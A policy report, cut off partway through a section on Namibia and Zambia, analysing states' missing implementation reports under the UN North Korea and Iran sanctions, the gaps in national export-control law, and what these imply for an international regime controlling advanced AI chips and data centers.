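# Missing National Reports on UN Sanctions Against Iran and North Korea, and What They Imply for an AI Compute Regime

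## What a sanctions implementation report is and who must file one

In 2006 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on two countries over their nuclear programs: North Korea in October, after its first nuclear test, and Iran in December. The Council has no customs service, police force or bank supervisor of its own, so its sanctions take effect only where national governments apply them. It therefore asked every UN member state to submit an implementation report, a written account of the laws and measures by which the state carries out a sanctions resolution. *The Value of Reporting* (Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans, 2023), written for the Small Arms Survey, a research center in Geneva, found that 62 of 192 states had filed nothing under any of the North Korea resolutions by October 2022. The Iran record was also poor. An international agreement on AI chips and data centers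 would probably depend on the same governments filing similar reports.

### How a resolution reaches a customs officer

Article 41 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to choose measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, and call on member states to apply them. Members must comply because they agree in Article 25 to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A sanctions resolution needs no ratification, and it places the same duties on countries without a Council seat as on those that voted for it.

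A Security Council resolution binds governments, but much of the trade it aims to stop is in private hands. In paragraph 8 of Resolution 1718, the first on North Korea, the Council decides that all member states "shall prevent" the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods to North Korea, whether by their nationals, through their territory or on ships and aircraft under their flag (United Nations, 2006). To stop a freight company's shipment, a government needs a law that makes the export illegal without a license, a port officer who knows the list of goods, and a penalty that a court can impose. States usually provide these through an export-control law. Freezing the money of listed persons requires a separate legal power over banks, and the immigration service has to turn listed officials away at the border. The Council let each state choose the means. It asked for the asset freeze "in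 accordance with their respective legal processes", and for cargo inspections in line with national legislation.

In October 2006, governments already differed over how much new law the sanctions on North Korea would require. The American ambassador said that the United States would rely on existing control lists drawn up by groups of supplier countries. Japan was closing its ports to North Korean ships and refusing all North Korean imports. Argentina's representative said that his country had agreed to implement every provision but did not intend to legislate on dual-use material, which has both civilian and military uses. These two statements seem to conflict, though he may have meant that existing Argentine law was enough. Nobody at the UN could tell without a written account of that law, which an implementation report is supposed to provide.

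The UN Security Council set up one committee for each country to collect the reports and run the sanctions. Its 1718 Committee oversees the North Korea measures. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It asks all states what they have done to implement the measures, examines their reports, takes up alleged violations, rules on exemption requests and adds names to the sanctions list. From 2009 until the end of April 2024, a small Panel of Experts helped it by investigating violations and assessing how states were implementing the measures. The 1737 Committee is the counterpart for Iran, and paragraph 18 of resolution 1737 sets out its tasks (UN Security Council's 1737 Committee, 2009). Whether that committee still exists has been in dispute since September 2025.

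### The resolutions and their deadlines

Atwood and colleagues list ten principal resolutions on North Korea. Eight of them, all but 2087 (2013) and 2356 (2017), call for implementation reports. There are four on Iran.

| Resolution | Sanctions on | Adopted | Report due after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | North Korea | October 2006 | 30 days |
| 1874 | North Korea | June 2009 | 45 days |
| 2094 | North Korea | March 2013 | 90 days |
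| 2270 | North Korea | March 2016 | 90 days |
| 2321 | North Korea | November 2016 | 90 days |
| 2371 | North Korea | August 2017 | 90 days |
| 2375 | North Korea | September 2017 | 90 days |
| 2397 | North Korea | December 2017 | 90 days |
| 1737 | Iran | December 2006 | 60 days |
| 1747 | Iran | March 2007 | 60 days |
| 1803 | Iran | March 2008 | 60 days |
| 1929 | Iran | June 2010 | 60 days |

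Every UN member state must file, whatever its size and whether or not it has ever traded with the target. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked all 193 members for *North Korea Sanctions* (2015) and listed North Korea itself as "Not submitted". The European Union passes common regulations to carry out the sanctions, but its member states still file individually.

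Each reporting deadline applies once and is counted from the day the resolution was adopted. States don't have to report annually, as they do under some arms-control agreements, though from resolution 1874 onward the Council also asked for further reports whenever the 1718 Committee requests them. A government that missed the thirty-day deadline in 2006 therefore had no new fixed deadline until the next resolution, almost three years later. Late reports are welcome, as are reports that cover several resolutions. Of the 670 North Korea reports that Atwood and colleagues examined, 154 dealt with more than one resolution, so the number of reports a state has sent is a poor guide to how many resolutions it has covered. States send their reports by letter or diplomatic note, and the 1718 Committee publishes them on its website beside a table showing which states have reported on which resolutions.

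The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), the last in the North Korea series, also calls for two reports on North Koreans working abroad. North Korea earns foreign currency from these workers, and paragraph 8 orders member states to send them home within 24 months. It exempts people who hold the host country's nationality and those whom refugee or human rights law protects from return. A midterm report was due after 15 months, in March 2019, covering the workers sent home in the first 12. If fewer than half had gone, the state had to explain why. A final report was due after 27 months, in March 2020. A government can write the general report under the same resolution by describing its laws, but for the midterm report it has to say how many workers have left relative to the total, so it must know how many North Koreans were working in the country to begin with.

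### "Calls upon" and "decides"

These paragraphs differ in legal force. In resolution 1718 the Council "calls upon" all member states to report within thirty days, and it uses the same verb for implementation reports in 1874 and, according to GAO, in 2094. Reporting became mandatory by December 2017 at the latest, when the Council wrote in paragraph 17 of 2397 that it "decides that Member States shall report". Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* uses "call on" for three of the resolutions in between, 2270, 2321 and 2371, but it summarises all three paragraphs in one sentence, so it would be unwise to rest a legal argument on its wording.

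The wording of the Iran resolutions changed in the opposite direction. In resolution 1737 the Council decided that all states shall report within 60 days, but in resolutions 1747, 1803 and 1929 it only called upon them to do so.

Diplomats choose these verbs carefully. During the negotiations on resolution 1874, China and Russia had several provisions on finance and cargo inspection changed from requirements to recommendations, according to diplomatic sources cited by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The changed provisions use the words "calls on". If that phrase marks a recommendation in the paragraphs on finance, it is natural to read it the same way in the paragraph on reporting.

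There is a respectable argument that "calls upon" can be binding. Under Article 41 of the Charter, the Council may call upon members to apply sanctions, and nobody takes those sanctions to be optional. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia that whether a Council text binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and the surrounding circumstances, so a single verb does not settle the question. Still, the drafters of resolution 1874 used "decides", "requires" and "calls upon" side by side, and it is hard to believe they meant the same thing by all three.

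This largely explains an apparent disagreement between two authorities. In May 2015, GAO wrote that the UN "calls upon" states to submit reports, while the same document described the sanctions themselves as something all members are required to implement. Only the first three of the eight resolutions existed then, and all three use "calls upon" for reporting. In March 2024, more than six years after resolution 2397, the chair of the UN Security Council's 1718 Committee told member states in the *Chair's statement* (2024) that reporting on how they had brought the sanctions into domestic law "is an obligation". Each was right about the texts then in force, although the chair attributed the duty to "various resolutions" without separating the stronger paragraphs from the weaker. Atwood and colleagues go further and treat all eight resolutions as imposing a legal obligation to report, which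 is plainly correct for resolution 2397 but arguable at best for resolution 1718.

The sanctions bind a state whether or not it has to report on them, so the lack of a reporting duty does not excuse a forbidden sale. The distinction between a request and a requirement affects how others may describe a state's failure to report. Ignoring the 2006 request disappointed the Council, whereas a government that has sent nothing since December 2017 has broken a Council decision. States that have never filed have sent nothing under Resolution 2397 either, so all of them have broken that decision. The older paragraphs affect only how many duties they have missed.

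The practical difference looks smaller than the legal one. Paragraph 17 of 2397 offers states the Panel of Experts' help in preparing their reports and sets no penalty for failing to send them. In the one early test of the stronger verb, Resolution 1737 required states to report on Iran by late February 2007. The Arms Control Association reported that on 23 March an American ambassador told the Council that about 70 percent of members had not yet done so. A month's delay is short for a foreign ministry, so this is weak evidence about who would eventually file, but it suggests that few governments had treated "shall" as urgent.

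### Guatemala's report of August 2024

Guatemala is a useful example because its filing record is mixed. In April 2015, GAO found that it had reported on resolution 1718 but on neither of the two that followed. By October 2022, Atwood and colleagues counted it among seven states in the Americas that had reported on all eight resolutions. The Permanent Mission of Guatemala to the United Nations (2024) then answered a 2 August 2024 communication about states' obligations under the North Korea sanctions with a new report, in its *Note verbale dated 19 August 2024*.

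The report is five paragraphs long and, with its covering note, fills two pages. The first paragraph lists ten resolutions, including the two that do not ask for a report. In the second, Guatemala says that its foreign ministry has continued to inform the relevant national authorities of their obligations, and that the country has adopted the "necessary national and international measures". The third comes closest to substance, naming the areas in which the authorities have acted: finance, the movement of people and goods, training and technical assistance, sea and air transport, and scientific cooperation. The last two are about Guatemala's public condemnation of North Korean missile tests, including more than ten press releases that year.

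That count of press releases is the most precise fact in the report. The report cites no law by name or number and mentions no penalty, licensing office, frozen account or inspected container. The Council had asked for "concrete measures", but the 1718 Committee could not tell from this report whether a Guatemalan company could lawfully ship a controlled machine tool to North Korea. Guatemala had reported before, and its earlier submissions may describe the laws that this one leaves out. Atwood and colleagues found that unspecific language and thin detail on how states had brought the sanctions into domestic law were general weaknesses of the reports. They add that the Committee tells the Council how many reports have arrived but not how good they are, which means Guatemala's five paragraphs count the same as a detailed report.

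The Committee's Implementation Assistance Notice No. 2 contains a checklist template for states writing a report. According to GAO, the template helps governments record the legislation, regulations, procedures or policies they have adopted to address the measures in the resolutions. It also makes gaps easier for both the government and the reader to see, because an empty box beside the asset freeze is much more noticeable than a missing sentence in a page of prose. But the checklist is optional, and states may write whatever they like instead.

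### Reports on particular incidents

In these resolutions, "report" can also mean an incident report, which notifies the committee of a particular suspected violation, seizure or inspection. A state that stops a ship and finds rocket parts, for example, is supposed to file one. Incident reports have separate rules. In paragraph 15 of resolution 1874, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009), the Council "requires" any member state that inspects or seizes suspect cargo to submit the details promptly. Paragraph 16 extends this to cases where the country whose flag a ship flies refuses to cooperate. The same resolution made implementation reports only a request, in paragraph 22. Resolution 2397 added a duty to notify the committee about sightings of listed vessels and what the state did about them.

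The best-known case began in Panama in 2013, when the authorities there searched a North Korean freighter, the *Chong Chon Gang*, and found arms from Cuba under thousands of bags of sugar. Panama alerted the 1718 Committee, and the Panel of Experts investigated. Notices like this are rare next to the volume of world shipping. In its annual report the UN Security Council's 1718 Committee (2016) mentions three letters about the interception of suspect shipments from North Korea. (GAO uses "incident reports" for the confidential papers that the Panel itself sent to the Committee after an investigation. The term here always means a notice from a state.)

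Every state must file an implementation report whether or not anything has happened there, so anyone can find the missing reports by checking the list of UN members against those that have filed. This doesn't work for incident reports, because a state that has sent none may have found nothing, never looked, or found something and kept quiet, and the UN cannot tell which.

Resolution 2397 also contains a few duties that fit neither description. States that supply crude oil to North Korea must report the amount to the Committee every 90 days. Suppliers of refined petroleum must report every 30 days and name the parties to each deal. These reports track a permitted trade so that the Committee can warn all states when the year's quota is nearly used up.

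### What an AI compute regime would ask for

In this report, an AI compute regime means a possible international agreement or Council measure under which governments control and report advanced AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models, and the data centers that hold them. A participating government might have to require licenses to export chips or re-export imported ones, keep a register of who holds the chips and where, and declare the location, owner and chip count of data centers above some size. It could report on licensing much as states now report on sanctions, by submitting the text of its export-control law. The register and the declarations would be closer to the worker reports and oil notices under resolution 2397, because a government can complete any of these only after counting something.

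## How many states never filed

Published figures on sanctions reporting often disagree because they measure different things, and the same record can look good on one measure and very poor on another. Some figures cover never-filers, the states that have sent no implementation report under any resolution of a sanctions regime. Others cover the states that filed on one particular resolution, or the reports a committee has received.

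### Why the counts differ

The Council asked 192 states to report on each of eight North Korea resolutions, which makes 1,536 requests. States had submitted 670 reports by October 2022. The share of requests answered is higher than the 44 percent obtained by dividing reports by requests, because 154 of the reports covered more than one resolution. This undercount is partly offset because Atwood and colleagues counted addenda and corrections as separate reports, and some states reported more than once on the same resolution.

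The study's regional averages give a better estimate. European states had reported on 6.7 of the eight resolutions on average, Asian states on 5, states in the Americas on 3.1 and African states on 2.3. In Oceania, Australia and New Zealand had reported on all eight, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu on one each, and the other ten states on none. Multiplying each average by the number of states in the region and adding the results gives about 770 answered requests, or half of the total.

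Few states were near that average. Sixty-nine had reported on seven or eight resolutions, 62 on none, and the other 61 on one to six. Ten of the 69 covered their resolutions in only one or two reports, while four states sent seven or eight reports that covered only four to six resolutions.

The number of never-filers is also a weak measure because it can hardly rise. A single report on one resolution takes a state off the list for good. The Marshall Islands answered only one of the eight requests, but that is enough to keep it off the list. In GAO's April 2015 count, 94 of 193 members (49 percent) had sent nothing on North Korea, while 158 (82 percent) had missed at least one of the three resolutions that then called for reports. The number of never-filers therefore leaves out 64 states that had filed something but not everything. Only 35 states had a complete record.

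### North Korea, 2007 to 2022

In early 2007 there was only one North Korea resolution to report on, so a state that had not filed on it had never filed on North Korea at all. Reports were due in November 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Slow on Iranian, NK Sanctions*, 46 states had reported by 10 January 2007 and 68 by 16 April. The European Union had also filed, but it is not counted here because it is not a UN member. Five months after the deadline, 123 of the 191 UN members other than North Korea, or 64 percent, had filed nothing.

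The committee's chair, Marcello Spatafora of Italy, was nonetheless pleased. UN News' *Implementation of sanctions against DPR Korea on track, UN says* quoted him as saying there was "not a single case" in which the committee had sensed resistance or backtracking. He could only have been judging the 68 states that had written to him. Of those, 31 said they already had the necessary legislation, 27 had adopted measures or were going to, and 10 had notified the responsible officials. So about one government in six had told the UN that it had the necessary laws.

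After that, filing on resolution 1718 almost stopped. The Panel of Experts reported to the UN Security Council (2010) that 73 states had filed on it by 30 April 2010, only five more than three years earlier. Forty-eight had filed on resolution 1874, about 80 on at least one of the two, and 112 on neither. If these figures are exact, 41 states had reported on both resolutions, 32 only on the earlier one and seven only on the later one.

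Charbonneau's June Reuters article, *U.N. Report Raises Concerns about North Korea Sanctions* (2010), put the number of non-filers at 111 rather than the Panel's 112. The Panel probably counted North Korea itself, since its 80 filers and 112 non-filers add up to the whole UN membership at the time. Either figure comes to 58 percent. The 111 included Myanmar, Syria and Iran, the countries to which the Panel believed North Korea was exporting nuclear and missile technology.

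GAO's 94 also includes North Korea, while the 62 never-filers of October 2022 do not. Leaving North Korea out throughout makes the series comparable:

| Date | Never-filers | Other member states | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 145 | 191 | 76% | Arms Control Association |
| April 2007 | 123 | 191 | 64% | Arms Control Association |
| Spring 2010 | 111 | 191 | 58% | Charbonneau |
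| April 2015 | 93 | 192 | 48% | GAO |
| October 2022 | 62 | 192 | 32% | Atwood and colleagues |

After the first rush, the number of never-filers fell slowly and fairly evenly, by 30 in the eight years to April 2015 and by 31 in the next seven and a half years. The number of reports grew much less evenly, with about 68 percent of the 670, or some 456, arriving after 2016. Even at eight reports each, the 31 new filers would have sent only 248. Much of the increase must therefore have come from governments that had already reported, and it did little to reduce the number of never-filers.

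The committee's own totals for the same period are broken down by resolution. The figures for the end of 2018 come from the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018), and those for August come from Security Council Report, a research organization in New York.

| Resolution | States that had filed, 6 August 2018 | Reports received, end of 2018 | End of 2018 as a share of 192 states |
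|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 (March 2016) | 110 | 111 | 58% |
| 2321 (November 2016) | 101 | 102 | 53% |
| 2371 (August 2017) | 82 | 84 | 44% |
| 2375 (September 2017) | 81 | 83 | 43% |
| 2397 (December 2017) | 60 | 66 | 34% |

The August figures show that the totals in the committee's report on 2018 are cumulative, rather than counts of reports received that year. They also limit how many states can have never filed. If 110 states had reported on resolution 2270 alone, at most 82 of the 192 UN members other than North Korea can have filed nothing.

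All five deadlines had passed by the end of March 2018, so every state missing from the table was late, but late states often file eventually. NK News' *Forty-two UN states file N. Korea sanctions reports so far*, an early count under resolution 2270, found about as many reports as there were on resolution 2094 of 2013. By August 2018, 110 states had reported on resolution 2270, whereas only 63 had reported on 2094 by October 2022. A count taken soon after a deadline is therefore a poor predictor of how many states will eventually report.

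The fewest states responded to the request for a midterm report on North Korean workers. Later in 2019, the Panel of Experts wrote, in a passage that Atwood and colleagues quote, that only 37 reports had arrived, from 19 percent of the 192 states. Comparing this with the general reports is a little unfair, because many governments had no North Korean workers to report on and some probably filed later, though a state with no such workers could have said so in one sentence.

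The latest published count of states that had never filed seems to be 62, from October 2022. In March 2024 the chair of the UN Security Council's 1718 Committee said that "a large number" of states had yet to submit their reports, but gave no figure. The Panel of Experts, which used to comment regularly on missing reports, ended in April 2024 because Russia had vetoed its renewal, as Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024) records. Anyone can still make a new count from the table on the committee's website, and it would almost certainly come to 62 or fewer.

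Whether 62 is unusually high depends on the comparison. In 2010 the Panel thought the response on North Korea was in line with responses to other Council requests for reports. It looks poor beside the response to resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. According to the United Nations, 185 countries had reported on that resolution by late 2024, so at least 54 of the 62 states that never filed on North Korea have reported to the Council on a closely related subject.

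### How the Small Arms Survey made its count

Atwood and colleagues collected every implementation report posted on the 1718 Committee's public website between 2006 and October 2022 under the eight resolutions. They counted the reports by submission date and recorded which resolutions each state had covered. They counted a report on several resolutions as one report but credited it to each resolution. They then sorted the 192 states into the UN Statistics Division's five regions and added data on income, political fragility and distance from North Korea.

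The result depends on the website being complete. NK News noted in its count that states may have sent reports that the UN had not yet posted. Missing reports would make the number of never-filers too high, but probably only slightly, since a state would be miscounted only if all of its reports were missing. The two studies agree well, but GAO's 2015 count also used UN records, so their agreement could not reveal a report that the UN received and failed to record.

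A larger limit is that the study generally did not examine the content of the reports, so a state that filed one as thin as Guatemala's does not count as never having filed. By October 2022, 130 states had filed, but the number that gave the committee usable information must be smaller.

### Iran, 2007 to 2011

Reporting on Iran started at almost the same level. By 23 March 2007, 58 states had reported under resolution 1737, according to the Arms Control Association. The other 70 percent of the 191 states besides Iran had not reported, which matches the American ambassador's figure. The states that had filed were further along than those reporting on North Korea, with 51 of the 58 saying they already had relevant legislation.

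The number rose quickly during 2007 and then levelled off. By 17 March 2008 the committee had 88 reports under resolution 1737 and 72 under resolution 1747, as Scoop's *Security Council receives additional reports on Iran sanctions* (2008) related, but only one under each had come in since 19 December. Nearly four years later, at the end of 2011, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2012) gave these totals:

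| Resolution | Reports by March 2008 | Reports by end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 (December 2006) | 88 | 96 |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 72 | 83 |
| 1803 (March 2008) | new | 77 |
| 1929 (June 2010) | not yet adopted | 77 |

Judging from the four totals alone, anywhere from none to 96 of the 192 members other than Iran could have never filed. The totals add up to 333 reports, but we can't tell from them how many states filed on more than one resolution. The upper limit of 96 comes from subtracting the largest total, 96 reports on resolution 1737, from 192. It is the right number only if every state that filed on a later resolution had also filed on 1737. Any state that skipped 1737 but reported on a later resolution would lower it.

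An annex to the committee's report lists the reports state by state. It includes 101 member states, which leaves 91, or 47 percent, that had filed nothing on Iran. The subtraction would have missed states such as Jamaica, which appears only under resolution 1803, and Namibia and San Marino, which appear only under 1929. The count of 91 may be off by one, because the annex lists 76 states under resolution 1929 but the committee's total is 77.

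According to the annex, 60 of the 101 states that filed had covered all four resolutions and 41 had covered only some. Colombia, Djibouti, Iraq, Montenegro and Nigeria each covered all four in one combined report, sent in 2011, up to four years after the first deadline. The committee evidently counted such a report once under each resolution, so its totals here measure coverage, not the number of documents. Two of Thailand's reports are marked "Not published", so a researcher working only from posted documents would have missed them.

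The reports were clustered in time. The annex contains 65 documents from 2008, when the Council adopted resolution 1803, and four from 2009, when it adopted nothing new on Iran.

Some states probably filed after 2011, but it is unclear how many. At the UN Security Council's *7469th meeting* (June 2015), the committee's chair encouraged states that had not yet reported to do so "as soon as possible" but gave no totals. The sanctions ended seven months later under the nuclear agreement with Iran. The best available count of states that never reported on the Iran sanctions is therefore the 91 from the end of 2011, which is probably somewhat too high for the day the sanctions ended.

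Governments were generally quicker to report on Iran than on North Korea. Five years after the first Iran resolution, 47 percent of states had filed no report. The share for North Korea was still 48 percent after eight and a half years. It fell to 32 percent only after another seven years and five more resolutions, which the Iran sanctions never had.

### Where the never-filers are

Sorting the Iran annex into the regions used by Atwood and colleagues puts the two regimes side by side.

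| Region | States | Never filed on North Korea, October 2022 | Never filed on Iran, end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 30 (56%) | 43 (80%) |
| Americas | 35 | 15 (43%) | 19 (54%) |
| Oceania | 14 | 10 (71%) | 12 (86%) |
| Asia | 46 | 7 (15%) | 15 (33%) |
| Europe | 43 | 0 | 2 (5%) |
| Total | 192 | 62 (32%) | 91 (47%) |

The dates are almost eleven years apart, so the lower figures for North Korea do not show that governments took those sanctions more seriously. The regions rank in the same order in both columns, which is the more useful result. Oceania has the highest share of never-filers but only 14 states, and Africa has by far the largest number of never-filers.

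Even fewer African states had reported on North Korea in 2010, when only two of Africa's 53 UN members had filed (South Sudan had not yet joined). The Panel of Experts found 112 states without a report that year: 51 African, 28 Asian, 25 Latin American or Caribbean, and 8 European. By October 2022, 24 African states had filed. Other regions also improved, so African states still made up 48 percent of those that had never filed, compared with 46 percent in 2010. They made up 47 percent of the states that had never filed a report on Iran.

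The number of reports is even more uneven across regions. European states make up 22 percent of UN members but had sent 44 percent of the reports on North Korea, while African states make up 28 percent and had sent 8 percent.

Reporting varies widely within regions. In the Americas, most of the missing reports are from Caribbean states, while seven states, including Brazil, Mexico and El Salvador, had reported on every resolution. In Western and Central Africa, fewer than a third of states had ever reported on North Korea, compared with half in Eastern Africa and three of five in Southern Africa. In Northern Africa, Egypt, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia had each reported on at least six resolutions, Algeria had reported on three, and Libya had sent no reports.

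Some states that never filed under one regime did file under the other. Libya and Bangladesh reported on Iran but not on North Korea. Libya had reported on three of the four Iran resolutions by 2008. Bangladesh, which has one of the world's hundred largest ports, reported on Iran in 2007 and had still sent nothing on North Korea by 2022. Iceland and Bosnia and Herzegovina are both missing from the Iran annex, but both had reported on North Korea by 2022. These four governments, at least, were able to write an implementation report.

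## States without export-control law

A state may fail to report because it has no export-control law to describe. This explanation is hard to test because a state can have a good deal of relevant law and still be unable to stop a shipment or punish the sender.

### What the law has to contain

Security Council decisions apply to citizens and companies only through national law, as Michel, Jankowitsch-Prevor and Paile-Calvo explain in *Controlling the trade of strategic goods*. The Small Arms Survey's *Arms Embargo Self-Assessment Tool*, a questionnaire for officials, describes several ways to put them into effect. Some states pass a general enabling act, which lets ministers bring each new resolution into force by regulation. The Netherlands has had a framework law for sanctions since 1977. Other governments issue a separate decree or cabinet order for each resolution. In some countries,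 the constitution automatically makes treaty obligations, including Council resolutions, part of domestic law.

A state where UN resolutions automatically have the force of law usually still needs a criminal law of its own to punish people who break the sanctions. Resolution 1718 tells states to prevent forbidden sales, but it doesn't make those sales a crime for the trader or set a fine or prison term. Criminal courts in most countries convict only under a rule that defined the offense and the punishment beforehand, so a prosecutor who has only the resolution has no charge to bring. The government may still sincerely tell the UN that it needs no new law, because automatic effect looks like the most complete arrangement.

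A ministry may be able to rely on direct effect to refuse a permit, and a country whose criminal code already punishes breaches of UN sanctions in general terms may need no further law. But the Council evidently thought direct effect was not always enough, because in resolution 1196 (1998) it encouraged states to consider making violations of its arms embargoes a criminal offense. South Africa, for example, extended its conventional arms act to cover UN sanctions, and its courts can impose a fine, 10 to 25 years in prison, or both. By contrast, Atwood and colleagues found implementation reports that cite no legislation and instead name the disarmament treaties the state has joined. The 1718 Committee cannot tell from such a report whether a court could convict anyone.

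The law also needs a list of goods that require a license. The North Korea resolutions already forbid listed goods, but smugglers rarely declare North Korea as the destination, so a state has to license the same goods for most other destinations as well. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, has no list. The detailed lists come mainly from four informal groups of supplier countries, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These lists have no legal force in a country until its own legislation adopts them, according to the Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide by officials, academics and industry specialists. Some countries outside the European Union copy the EU's list, which combines the lists from all four groups.

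The guide advises states to put the scope, powers and penalties in the act and leave the list of controlled items to secondary legislation, which a ministry can change quickly. Malaysia's trade ministry needed only a directive under a 2010 act to place controls on advanced AI chips in July 2025 (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025).

Export-control lists define goods by technical thresholds, so a buyer can avoid them by ordering goods that fall just below the thresholds. A catch-all rule closes this gap by requiring a license for unlisted goods when the intended use is suspect. Under the basic EU rule, an exporter needs a license once the authorities have warned it. Member states may also require one whenever the exporter has grounds for suspicion, as Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions do. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists Austria, Finland and Sweden among the states that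 have adopted this stricter rule, and the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal among those that have not.

Some dangerous trade involves no export in the ordinary sense. Goods in transit cross one country on their way to another. In transshipment, workers move goods from one ship or aircraft to another. A broker arranges a sale between two other countries and may never see the goods. An act that licenses only exports does not cover any of these activities. EU law, as restated in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), controls listed goods in transit through the Union as well as those leaving it.

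### One machine tool in two ports

Suppose a European factory sells a machine tool precise enough to be on the nuclear dual-use list. The export license lists a car-parts maker in Asia as the user. At a port on the way, the container is unloaded into a bonded warehouse. A local trading firm has arranged for a second ship to take it to a buyer who works for North Korea, with new papers listing it as "workshop equipment".

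If the port is in a state whose law has every element, the freight forwarder needs a transshipment license, because the tool is on the national list. To get one, the forwarder has to say who will use the tool. The licensing officer asks for the original export license and sees that the names don't match. If the factory had built the tool slightly below the listed precision, the officer could still have required a license under the catch-all rule. The trading firm also needed a brokering license, and would have needed one even if the container had never passed through the port. Customs can hold the container while officials sort this out. Prosecutors can charge the firm's director, because the enabling act makes it an offense to supply North Korea.

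Now suppose that the port's state has the same list, catch-all rule and penalties, but its act covers only exports, defined as goods that leave the country after clearing customs there. The container never cleared customs on the way in, so legally it is not an export. The forwarder needs no license, and nobody has to produce an end-user certificate. A suspicious officer could still seize the container under the sanctions rules by showing that it was bound for North Korea. But the papers name another buyer, and there is no license application that could expose the mismatch, so the container leaves the port.

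Real cargoes have taken similar routes out of North Korea. The Small Arms Survey cites two that the Panel of Experts described in 2010. In July 2009 the United Arab Emirates seized a military shipment from the container ship *ANL Australia*. It was declared as spare parts for an oil boring machine and had changed ships several times between North Korea and its declared destination in Iran. The other cargo was tank parts for the Republic of Congo, described as bulldozer parts and packed in containers lined with sacks of rice. It left Dalian in China in October 2009 and changed ships at Port Klang in Malaysia before South Africa seized it in Durban. Officials in Dalian or Port Klang might have stopped it earlier, but they would have needed both a reason to open the containers and the legal power to do so.

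### How many states have such a law

Resolution 1540 has required every state to have export controls since 2004. The 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, keeps a table for each state, called a matrix, that records whether the state has legislation on exports, transit, transshipment and related services. But neither the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022) nor its 2025 briefing of the same title includes a count of national laws.

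In an August 2025 debate, South Korea's representative noted that the template for the matrices dated from 2017 (United Nations, *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, 2025). The committee had not agreed on its work program for the year, and some of its expert posts were vacant.

The most useful count comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington. Its *Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries and territories on their trade controls, using information gathered in 2022 and 2023. For legislation, the group used the 1540 matrices approved in 2020, states' own reports and legal databases, and its own searches for each country. It sorted export laws by the goods they cover. The last column of the table leaves out North Korea and the seven places in the index that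 are not UN members.

| What the export law covers | Countries and territories | UN members except North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Arms, nuclear goods and nuclear dual-use goods | 76 | 73 |
| Arms and nuclear goods, but not dual-use goods | 6 | 6 |
| Nuclear material and equipment, under nuclear safety and security laws | 28 | 27 |
| Conventional arms only | 35 | 35 |
| At most small arms or radioactive material | 55 | 51 |

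Only 38 percent of UN members have a law with an adequate list of goods. The share with every element must be lower, because these categories don't cover transit and transshipment, which the index scores separately. Albright and colleagues could not find a licensing process for dual-use goods in Kenya, Panama or Thailand, although all three are in the top category. Progress is slow. They name Morocco as the only country to have joined the top category since their 2021 edition, although their table puts it one category lower. Chile, Laos and Tunisia had drafted comprehensive laws but not passed them.

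The count could be too high or too low. A team that relies partly on internet searches will miss some laws, especially in countries that publish little online. The researchers also complain that some governments present environmental laws to the 1540 Committee as export controls, so a matrix may overstate a state's controls if nobody has read its law closely.

Guatemala's August 2024 report left open whether a company there could lawfully ship a controlled machine tool to North Korea. The index puts Guatemala in its third category, for countries whose laws cover nuclear material and equipment but not dual-use goods. If that is right, the company would need no export license for the tool, and only a separate sanctions rule could make the shipment illegal.

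### Whether states without the law are the ones that don't report

At first sight, the explanation seems to fit the filing record. The next table compares whether states have the law with the record of their filings on North Korea that Atwood and colleagues compiled. It counts a state as having the law if it is in either of the top two categories.

| Region | States | Have the law, 2022–23 | Had filed at least once, October 2022 |
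|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 (6%) | 24 (44%) |
| Americas | 35 | 6 (17%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asia | 46 | 25 (54%) | 39 (85%) |
| Europe | 43 | 43 (100%) | 43 (100%) |
| Oceania | 14 | 2 (14%) | 4 (29%) |
| Total | 192 | 79 (41%) | 130 (68%) |

Regions with more export-control law also file more reports, but much of this apparent pattern comes from Europe, which is a special case. The EU is the only regional organization with a common legal basis for controlling exports, brokering, transit and transshipment, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Its 27 members share a framework that governments elsewhere have to write for themselves.

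The totals weaken this explanation, however. Since 130 states had filed and only 79 have the law, at least 51 reported without it. The index would have to be wrong about 51 countries for that group to disappear. Colombia, El Salvador and Sudan are in the lowest category, yet each had reported on all eight resolutions. So had Eritrea, Togo and the Dominican Republic, whose export laws cover only conventional arms. Iceland, which has a comprehensive law, had reported on two.

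Nothing in the resolutions stops a government without an export-control law from filing an implementation report. The report covers asset freezes, travel bans and shipping as well as exports, so the government may still have something to describe. It can also report what it intends to do. It may be embarrassed to admit that it has no law, which could well delay the report or make it vaguer.

### Namibia and Zambia

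Namibia passed its Prevention and Combating of Terrorist and Proliferation Activities Act in 2014. A section on Security Council resolutions provides for publishing the names of sanctioned people and organizations, freezing their funds, prohibiting trade in certain weapons and related materials, and informing sanctions committees of what Namibia has done. It also defines offenses and penalties. In 2017 Namibia sent its first report on North Korea, which covered six resolutions and cited the act as enabling full implementation.

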